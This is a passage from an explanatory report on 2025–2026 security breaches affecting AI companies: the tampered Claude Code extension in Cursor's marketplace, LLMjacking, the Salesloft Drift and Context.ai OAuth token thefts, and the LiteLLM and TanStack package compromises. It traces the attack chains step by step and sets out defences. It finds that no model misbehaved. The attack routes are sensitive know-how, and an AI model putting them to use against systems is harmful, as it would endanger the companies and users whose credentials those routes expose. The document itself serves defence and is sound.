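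Those services contained archived source code, customer support emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. One credential from the exposed internal data let the attacker go from reading old records to changing files in the marketplace where Cursor's users download extensions. Cursor has since added scanning for secrets across its code repositories and begun extending it to other internal data. Such scanning might have revealed this credential before the attacker found it.

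Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from a public collection called Open VSX and keeps copies in a cache for fast delivery. The attacker put altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, directly into the cache. The originals in Open VSX stayed clean, so Cursor would have detected the change if it had compared each cached file with its original before delivering it. After the attack, Cursor checked every other extension in the marketplace and found them all authentic.

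The marketplace offered the altered extension from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The extension carried Anthropic's genuine identifier, so users who checked the publisher's name would have seen nothing wrong. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions during those 11 hours.

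The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to set up lasting remote access for the attacker. Its effect was limited on most Windows and Mac computers because the malicious code contained mistakes and extensions normally lack administrator rights. At most 5,000 people received the extension, and the attacker could probably control far fewer computers. Uninstalling it was not enough, because the means of remote access could remain. The security company Sophos also advised replacing any credentials that the computer could reach. Programmers' computers often hold many credentials, so a working version could have started similar chains of breaches at other companies.

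Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion. The company deactivated Fireworks' key and began to cancel other credentials; according to its account, this happened before the release of the extension. If that order is right, the attacker no longer needed the key, because the copied data had already provided other ways in. A company in this position has to cancel the stolen key and every secret in the data it gave access to, then do the same for each system those secrets opened. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

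A separation between systems prevented a much worse outcome. Cursor releases its editor from a code-hosting system that the attacker never entered, and the keys that certify its official updates were not exposed. With access to both, the attacker might have been able to send malicious code to all of Cursor's users.

Anthropic did not publish the altered copies of the extension, though the extension's name could easily lead people to blame the company. The attacker exploited no flaw in Anthropic's product, and Microsoft confirmed that its extension marketplace had never carried the altered copies. The malicious code ran alongside Claude and did not depend on it, so even perfect behaviour by the model would have made no difference. The model's behaviour did not cause the earlier steps either. An agent that reads a configuration file at a programmer's request is doing its job, and the fault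 lies in keeping the resulting record without removing the secrets.

Cursor accepted more responsibility than Notion did. It wrote that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Its own account supports this, since Cursor had most of the opportunities to stop the attack after Fireworks lost one key.

### Why thieves want access to models

Fireworks attributes the early October intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group that practises LLMjacking, the trade in stolen access to AI models. Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response company Mandiant described it on 2 November.

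In a summary of their findings, Greig explains that some groups specialise in breaking into companies, then hand the access to others who sell it. Buyers generally don't need to see a stolen key, because sellers can run an illicit gateway that uses the key to forward buyers' requests. Since the key's owner pays for the computing, the seller can undercut the hosting provider's price and still make a profit.

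LLMjacking can run up enormous charges for the victim within hours, whereas criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers use up resources gradually. Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. These figures are not typical, because they come from companies whose losses were serious enough for them to call in outside investigators. A spending limit on each key would cap the loss, but one set too low can shut down the owner's product on a busy day.

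The motive fits some of what happened at Fireworks. An LLMjacking group would look for the keys stored in evaluation jobs, since many of them presumably gave access to other companies' models. The motive doesn't fit the Uber theft well, because a driver's licence gives no access to a model. The thieves may have taken whatever they could reach, or someone with different aims may have had the same credentials.

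Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) cautions that the attribution is Fireworks' own claim, which the outlet could not check. According to the Claims Journal report, Fireworks linked the group to the early October intrusion but did not name anyone responsible for the one on 24 October, so the attribution is also less complete than some summaries suggest.

Other companies that serve software developers reported break-ins at about the same time. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covered three of them on 4 November. WorkOS supplies login systems for business software, Northflank runs customers' programs in the cloud, and Trigger.dev runs long automated tasks, including AI workflows. Arghire links these disclosures to a wider pattern in which hackers steal AI access tokens for LLMjacking and use AI-assisted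 tools to speed up their attacks.

All three companies are attractive targets for that purpose because they can handle many customers' credentials. The timing does not show that the people who attacked Fireworks also attacked these companies. Google's researchers attribute LLMjacking to various groups in several parts of the world, so unconnected thieves could easily have carried out several break-ins in a few weeks.

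### Did one intrusion cause all three losses?

Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder first obtained the company's internal credentials. An employee might have fallen for a phishing message, or a key might have leaked in code. Without knowing the method, other companies can't check whether they are vulnerable to it, and Fireworks' customers can't judge whether its repairs fixed the cause.

David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor. The dates connect Uber's loss to the misuse of credentials in early October. Notion's loss is harder to trace to one intrusion. Fireworks first contacted Notion nine days after the intrusion into the development machines, which suggests that Notion's transcripts were on those machines, but the early October intruder also reached some customers' datasets. Cursor doesn't say when its key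 was stolen, and it could have been taken in either intrusion.

A single group could have carried out all of it. Someone with Fireworks' internal credentials could have found both the access to Uber's storage and the key to Cursor's traces, and a group that sells model access would have good reason to want a way into thousands of programmers' computers. But stolen credentials are also bought and sold in this market, so whoever altered the extension may have bought a key from the original thief and never entered Fireworks' systems. Fireworks could help settle this by publishing which secrets each intruder read and when. Uber and Cursor could compare the network addresses the thieves connected from, though a match would be more informative than a difference, because attackers often change addresses.

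## How can a token held by an AI add-on open its customers' accounts?

Fireworks' customers had given it API keys and storage credentials. Many AI add-ons instead hold OAuth tokens, which an employee can grant in a few clicks without handling a secret. In August 2025, intruders used tokens held by the chat add-on Drift to copy data from its customers' accounts. The following spring, intruders used a token from an AI office assistant to reach the cloud platform Vercel, where they read secrets Vercel stored for its customers.

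### From the consent screen to the token

Drift's chatbot talks to visitors on a company's website and passes likely buyers to the sales team. For this it needs access to the company's account at Salesforce, whose software keeps records of customers, sales and support requests. Under the OAuth standard that Hardt edited, the company grants that access as follows:

1. An administrator clicks a button in Drift, and the browser moves to Salesforce's own login page. The administrator enters a password and any second factor there, so Drift sees neither.
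2. Salesforce shows a consent screen with the application's name and the scopes it wants, such as permission to read records or change them.
3. If the administrator approves, Salesforce sends the browser back to Drift with a short-lived code. Drift's server exchanges the code, together with a secret that identifies Drift, for an access token and usually a refresh token.
4. Drift attaches the access token to each request. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request.
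5. When the access token expires, Drift presents the refresh token and receives a new one. Nobody has to log in again, so the connection can outlast the project it was meant for.

The password and second factor matter only in the first step. After that, the token serves as proof that someone passed those checks. An ordinary access token is a "bearer token", which works for anyone who presents it, so a thief who sends it from another computer gets the same data as Drift would. Changing the administrator's password doesn't necessarily cancel the token.

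A thief generally can't use the longer-lived refresh token without the secret that identifies the application, but someone who has broken into the application's servers may find both.

### How intruders obtained Drift's tokens

Salesloft, the sales software company that owns Drift, hired Google's incident-response firm Mandiant to investigate. According to the findings on Salesloft's security notices page, the *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025, more than four months before the thefts from customers.

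Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that can run with the build system's credentials. Mandiant also found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and had copied secrets stored in environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

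SpecterOps, a security company, argues in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that Salesloft managed deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who broke into GitHub could also get into AWS. Salesloft's summary does not state this link, but the theft of secrets is consistent with it. Salesloft also has not explained how the intruder got the GitHub tokens.

CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained why it kept customers' OAuth tokens in its cloud environment. Drift has to present a token every time the chatbot looks something up, so its servers need access to the tokens. Salesloft has also not said what else an intruder in that environment had to get past, which would be more useful to know.

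Salesloft held the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, so each customer's Salesforce data was only as safe as Salesloft's AWS environment. According to SpecterOps, though, most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce.

### Ten days of copying

The thefts from Salesforce accounts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group. The intruder exported large volumes of data from many companies' accounts, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Google concluded that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. They also deleted records of the export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still work out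 what had happened.

Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told the news site CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation connected to Drift. The intruder then used a program to automate the theft for each company. The thefts did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's own software.

The figure of more than 700 organisations comes from McLellan's colleague Austin Larsen, who called them "potentially impacted" in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Later accounts often drop the word "potentially", but the total includes at least one company, the login provider Okta, that the intruder targeted without success. The number that lost data is therefore smaller, but nobody quoted in these accounts says by how much.

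The stolen data contained working secrets. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that victims' secrets were in it (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). In late August, McLellan said Mandiant had not seen anyone use the secrets in its current investigations.

However, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) found an attempt in its logs. On 9 August the intruder tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare could not establish where the token came from. Another Drift customer's data is a plausible source, because the intruder did not enter Cloudflare's own Salesforce account until three days after the test. If so, the intruder was already testing stolen tokens on the second day of the campaign.

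Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected, which turned out to be wrong. On 28 August Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for companies. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the stolen tokens also covered Slack, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, and OpenAI. The intruder could have opened those services too, but public evidence of use exists only for Salesforce and the email accounts.

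Salesloft could cancel the OAuth connections centrally by replacing the secrets that identified Drift, but customers who had connected Drift to other software with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion ends on 5 September, which suggests suspicious activity continued for two weeks after the August revocation.

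Several people on a Telegram channel claimed responsibility. Larsen told Krebs that they seemed to know only what the press had reported, and that no compelling evidence linked the thefts to any known group.

### Why Cloudflare lost data and Okta did not

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, but Drift's token could also read Cloudflare's support cases, which was much more access than that job required. The intruder logged in on 12 August, spent several days studying how the account was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes.

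Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support requests, but people with a technical problem sometimes paste in a log or a key. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. It could not replace passwords that customers had pasted in for other companies' services, so it warned those customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Part of the delay was due to Salesforce and Salesloft, which did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, three days after they had revoked the add-on's tokens.

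The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but still lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler's security chief Sam Curry explains that the company left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. This precaution was sensible, but it left a working credential with a supplier that Zscaler no longer used.

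Okta was still using Drift when the intruder tried Drift's token for Okta's Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the token only from approved network addresses, and the intruder connected from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

Such lists are rare because they are tedious to set up. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the work can take days or weeks of testing and requires help from every vendor involved. Salesforce lets customers restrict connected applications by address, and Drift had published its addresses before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Any of Drift's Salesforce customers could therefore have restricted it as Okta did, but many software services do not offer the setting.

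Okta's result does not show that address lists stop a determined intruder. Bradbury described "a short burst of attempts", probably from one script that tried each company in turn and moved on when it failed. The intruder had also been inside Drift's AWS environment, and an address list might not have stopped requests sent from there, as at Fireworks.

A stronger protection ties the token to the software that requested it. *OAuth DPoP* (Fett, 2023) describes one method, in which the application uses a private cryptographic key to sign a short proof that accompanies each request. The receiving service checks that the proof matches the key tied to the token, so the token can't be used without that key. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standard, lists tokens of this kind in its security guidance as a countermeasure to the misuse of stolen ones. The method would have stopped the Drift thefts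 if the private key had been out of the intruder's reach, but not if Drift had kept it with the tokens.

Other customers were less affected because they had connected less to Drift. The security company Sophos used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, which significantly reduced the risk to customers' data, according to its *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025). The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce account was untouched but that one email account was exposed through Drift Email.

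### From an office assistant to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, a small AI company that was not one of its suppliers.

Context.ai had launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in other applications if users allowed it. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Context.ai then stored a token in its own AWS environment that gave access to part of Vercel's Google Workspace.

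Context.ai found and stopped an intrusion into that environment in March 2026. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down a product does not cancel such tokens, because Google issued them and decides whether to accept them. If Context.ai had assumed in March that the tokens were stolen, it could have had them revoked and warned the users who had granted them.

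How the intruder got into Context.ai is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* points to malware that steals saved passwords, which infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The browser history showed that the employee had looked for Roblox cheats, which often carry such malware. Hudson Rock, which sells access to data from infected computers, found no other infection at Context.ai in its records and considered this one the highly probable starting point.

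A timeline by the security company Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention malware, so the infection is still better described as likely. Hudson Rock also wrote that cancelling the employee's passwords promptly would have prevented the whole attack. That is true only if Hudson Rock is right about how the attack began, and the claim also promotes its own product.

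Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the route in a bulletin that it updated until it closed the incident on 16 October. The intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account and from there got into the employee's Vercel account. The intruder then reached an internal Vercel environment and could list and decrypt customers' environment variables there.

The bulletin does not explain how control of the Google account led to the Vercel account. The employee may have logged in to Vercel through Google, or the intruder may have read a login link or reset message in the employee's email. Either route would make broad access to someone's mailbox more dangerous than it appears on a consent screen.

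Vercel encrypts all of its customers' environment variables, but by default it could decrypt them, for example to show them to the customer. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value again. The intruder obtained variables without this mark. Vercel calls them "non-sensitive", which means only that the customer had not chosen the "sensitive" setting. In its bulletin, Vercel advised customers to treat any keys, tokens and database credentials among them as exposed.

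Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of other accounts that the intruder had compromised, plus a few with signs of a separate compromise that did not seem to have started at Vercel. The company warned customers that deleting their projects would not invalidate the stolen secrets.

Many programmers use Vercel's free software libraries in their own products, so tampering with the libraries could have spread the attack much further. Vercel checked its published packages with several partners, including GitHub and Microsoft, and found no tampering. It has since introduced stronger default settings for environment variables.

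Vercel called Context.ai the origin of the incident, and Context.ai replied that Vercel's own settings had apparently let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both descriptions are accurate. Context.ai lost the token, and Vercel could have required an administrator's approval before an outside application received that much access. The employee deserves the least blame, because people who see a consent screen have to judge the security of a company they know almost nothing about.

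### Did it matter that these were AI products?

Both cases are confirmed breaches, and both pass the counterfactual test. Nothing in either company's account of what happened suggests that a model did anything wrong, and the stolen tokens would have been just as useful if the chatbot or office agent had behaved perfectly.

The two suppliers got their tokens in different ways. Companies had deliberately chosen Drift, and Curry said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. An employee at Vercel had personally decided to use Context.ai's product, so a review of Vercel's official suppliers would probably have missed it. The break-in at Salesloft exposed hundreds of companies to much the same theft, while the intruder at Context.ai used one employee's token to get deep into Vercel and then reach its customers. Yagub Rahimov, who runs the AI company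 Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the two breaches "worked the same way", because each thief used a valid token within its permissions. He is right about the first step, but the intruder at Vercel then had to take several more.

AI made little difference in the Drift case, because a web form that sends enquiries to Salesforce would need a similar connection. In October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, which companies use to manage relationships with their customers. Okta said the attack used the same method and exposed more than 200 organisations. The case serves as a rough control, because Okta's account of the attack does not depend on any AI feature of the product.

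The argument that AI mattered is stronger for Context.ai. Its agents were meant to work across a user's applications, and it is hard to predict which files or messages an agent will need for future tasks. The easiest solution is to ask for access to everything at the start, and a user who wants a useful agent has a reason to agree. Access to a whole account would be harder to justify for a program that only converts documents. Even so, the danger came from the permission. Any other application holding the same token would have given an attacker the same access, and Context.ai's statement does not make clear whether the employee could have used the product with fewer permissions.

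CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as strongly suspecting that the attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI". He cited their speed and their understanding of Vercel's systems. Rauch may be right, but speed is weak evidence, because the Drift intruder copied Cloudflare's support cases in minutes with an ordinary script and Salesforce's own export function.

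Agents also don't technically need broad, lasting access. In August 2026 Vercel released a product that gives an agent a short-lived token for each task, such as permission to read a single code repository. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026), in *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, argue that locking a permanent token in a vault makes it harder to steal but "no less dangerous once stolen". They are selling the alternative, however, and it has limits. How narrow a token can be depends on what the other service allows, and an intruder who controls the agent's own server could keep requesting new tokens for as long as the break-in lasts. But a token that Context.ai had requested for one presentation would probably have expired long before anyone at Vercel needed to know it had been stolen.

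## How did one tampered software library spread through AI companies?

In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP added credential-stealing code to two releases of the LiteLLM gateway. The group could publish under LiteLLM's name because it had already tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. TeamPCP reached its victims through software they had installed themselves, whereas the thefts through Drift and Context.ai depended on tokens that customers had granted to a supplier.

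### How trust passes from a registry to a user's computer

Most software consists largely of other people's libraries. Programmers download them as packages from a registry, a public collection such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An installer fetches each package along with every other package it depends on, directly or indirectly. A company can therefore run a library that none of its programmers chose or even heard of.

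PyPI accepts a new version of a project from anyone with a valid publishing credential for it. PyPI relies partly on outside researchers to scan packages and report malware, because programmers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's users therefore have to trust its developers to keep their publishing credential safe.

In many projects, the automated build system holds the publishing credential. If all its steps run in one environment, a tampered tool can read the credential even if the tool has nothing to do with publishing.

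Pinning a version means telling the installer exactly which release to fetch. In examples from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the entry "litellm==1.80.0" installs only version 1.80.0, while "litellm>=1.80" lets the installer take the newest release, even one that an attacker published a minute ago. A lock file pins every package a program uses, including the indirect ones, and records a hash of each, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The installer can then reject a file whose hash doesn't match.

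But pinned software also misses security fixes until somebody changes the pin. PyPI recommends combining lock files with a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores releases less than, for example, three days old, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated GitHub workflows in late February and stole a powerful access token. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers could still get in.

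On 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with a ready-made step that other projects add to their build systems to run the scanner. Those projects usually choose a version of the step by its tag, a label that maintainers can move from one copy of the code to another. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so a project that had chosen an old version by one of those tags received the malicious code instead. Pinning the commit hash, which identifies the exact code, would have prevented this. The malware ran first and the real scan followed, so the results looked normal.

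Aqua detected the attack about three hours later and began removing the malicious copies. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more.

LiteLLM's build system ran a tampered copy of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three contributing causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The build system fetched Trivy without pinning a version, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and permanently stored the credentials for publishing LiteLLM there as environment variables. Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented the theft or made the stolen credential much less useful.

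The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes direct uploads to PyPI that bypassed the project's normal release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so customers who inspected it would not have found the tampering.

Early accounts differed on how the attackers published the tampered releases. LiteLLM suspected that they had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, while the security company CloudSEK wrote that the compromised build had published the releases. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts covered different stages of the same attack. This fits PyPI's explanation that Trivy exposed a publishing token, which the attackers then used to upload the releases.

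The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers.

The attack was discovered because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) explains that a plug-in running inside Cursor's editor had brought LiteLLM onto the computer as an indirect dependency, and that the engineer traced the fault with the help of Claude Code. Trend Micro commented that the industry "got lucky", since better-written malware would have kept running unnoticed.

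The advice to wait three days before installing anything new would have protected each company that followed it, because PyPI removed the tampered releases on the day they appeared. But if everyone had waited, no computer would have crashed that morning, and the discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages.

### Why a gateway library is a rich target

A computer that runs LiteLLM may hold keys for several model providers, and attackers can use any of them for LLMjacking. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 found that the malware read the environment variables where programs usually keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

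LiteLLM is also very widely used. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates that it has about 3.4 million downloads a day and notes that orchestration frameworks such as DSPy and CrewAI can install it without the user asking for it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious releases. The packages' developers may well have used lock files for their own work, but those files don't protect people who later install the packages, because the installer chooses versions afresh.

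LiteLLM had taken more care with the software it shipped to customers than with its own build system. It distributes the gateway as a ready-to-run bundle with pinned package versions, and customers who used the official bundle were not affected in March.

Attackers don't need an AI product for this kind of theft. Datadog Security Labs recorded that the same campaign reached Telnyx, a library for telephone services, three days after the LiteLLM releases. The malware took any credential it could find, and almost any popular library would have put it on many computers. A gateway such as LiteLLM has the added attraction that its users are likely to have model keys worth reselling.

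### How long, how many installations and how many credentials?

LiteLLM's maintainers wrote that the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch put the time at 46 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops further downloads. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The shorter estimates would also mean that PyPI blocked the releases before it received the first malware report, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

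The difference matters because a company that checks its records for only the first 40 minutes may miss infected machines. LiteLLM advised users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which covers all of these timelines.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases, while FutureSearch counted 46,996. Both figures may be right, since FutureSearch counted only downloads within a 46-minute window. PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a specific version and so installed the newest one.

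Neither figure is the number of victims, because one company can account for hundreds of downloads if its build system downloads the package every time a programmer saves a change. FutureSearch attributed 14,532 of the downloads it counted to version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only on computers that loaded the gateway server.

Estimates of the stolen credentials vary even more. In March, Comparitech (2026) reported around 500,000. In August, CloudSEK published a searchable dataset built from roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. Kurmi (2026) counted 78,330 distinct secrets from 2,186 organizations in that dataset. Hudson Rock linked an archive of almost exactly the same size to 2,488 corporate domains (CyberInsider, 2026).

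Kurmi's figure is better supported than the early estimate because it comes from counting the secrets in a known dataset. But it covers the whole campaign from 19 to 24 March, and most of the exposure came from Trivy. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations in the data and found that the attackers had collected files from 2,085 of them before the LiteLLM releases existed. SOCRadar still put LiteLLM in the title of its analysis, as did much of the press. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM's maintainers give a number for credentials stolen through LiteLLM alone, and one can't be calculated from the August data.

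The dataset lists NVIDIA, Cisco and Siemens, among others. The Hacker News cautions that a listing indicates whose systems a file came from but does not show that anyone used the credentials in it. But the FBI warned on 2 July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the theft, and SOCRadar saw a broker offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data on Telegram.

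Some of the damage is well documented. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and copy about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Checkmarx said that attackers had used credentials stolen through Trivy to access its code on GitHub and publish malicious files.

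### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data that improves AI models. According to Fortune (2026), its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Around the start of April, Mercor confirmed a security incident connected to LiteLLM. It described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. It said it had contained the intrusion, and it hired outside investigators.

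An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed much more, offering about four terabytes of data for sale, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. It also released a sample of what it said was Mercor's data, including Slack messages and ticketing system records, according to SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. If genuine, the sample would show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not how much.

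It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM releases to TeamPCP. Lapsus$ could have bought stolen credentials from TeamPCP, worked with it, or entered Mercor separately.

Mercor's customers had reason to worry about their own secrets as well as the experts' personal details, because the tasks an AI developer sets for those experts can reveal which abilities it wants to improve and how it measures them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the attack had exposed training methods. Two days earlier, Fortune had called reports of exposed customer datasets unconfirmed.

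Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to WIRED reporting cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). As a result, some contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours and lost income, though they had no part in the failure. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, and that a class action over the breach covered more than 40,000 people.

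The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, in April reportedly found it using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor. If that information came from this breach, the tampering with a security scanner in March helped the group gain access.

### When attackers control the build system

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build system and began moving to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the permanent publishing token with short-lived credentials issued to the project's build system. This leaves no long-lived token to steal. FutureSearch wrote that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack. It would at least have closed the route the attackers took, but it offers little protection against attackers who control the build system.

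On 11 May an attacker took that route at TanStack, a project that publishes widely used JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own investigation. The attacker exploited an unsafe workflow, planted files in a cache that the build system reused, and extracted a token while the system was running. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

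The attacker never needed a maintainer's npm credentials. GDS K S (2026) points out in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* that the compromised packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of which build system produced a package and from what source. The attestations were valid because TanStack's real build system had produced the packages, so checking them would have falsely reassured a user.

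The attack was part of a campaign called "Mini Shai-Hulud", which spread through npm and PyPI. The malware was a worm that stole credentials and used them to spread to more packages. The security company Socket suspects TeamPCP of carrying out the attack, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026).

The worm also reached the French AI developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the campaign counts more than 170 compromised npm packages and two compromised PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of the library that programmers use to call Mistral's models. The malware ran when a program loaded the library. The tampered release shows that the attackers could publish software under Mistral's name, but not that they reached the company's models or its customers' data. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of using the library.

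TanStack's packages also exposed Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intruders reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' live systems. Grafana Labs hired Mandiant to check this finding.

LiteLLM itself published malware again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM placed in a public code repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the file and noted that it had to cancel the exposed keys, but it never cancelled the master key.

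An intruder used the key on 10 October, more than four months later. The agents on the platform proposed changes to code on GitHub, which requires a token. LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The intruder took that token and used it to collect two engineers' tokens and other credentials, mainly looking for keys to AI models.

Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to deliver fixes faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The intruder started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, but that would have left more obvious traces.

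The malicious version reached PyPI and LiteLLM's container registries, which supply ready-to-run copies of its software, so using an official copy did not guarantee safety. The malicious release stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could run. At the time of Martin's report, no organisation that installed the release had publicly confirmed a breach.

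Both attacks on LiteLLM followed an incomplete clean-up. Aqua replaced most of its credentials in March but left some that still worked, and LiteLLM removed an exposed key from public view without cancelling it. Replacing every credential is slow and can break running systems, but a single missed one can still give an attacker access. After the October attack, LiteLLM decided to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think were stolen.

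### Did any model have to misbehave?

The March attack went from a GitHub token through a scanner and a publishing token to an installer. None of these steps called a language model. The malicious releases would have stolen the same credentials even if every model behind LiteLLM had worked perfectly or received no requests. The same is true of the TanStack packages.

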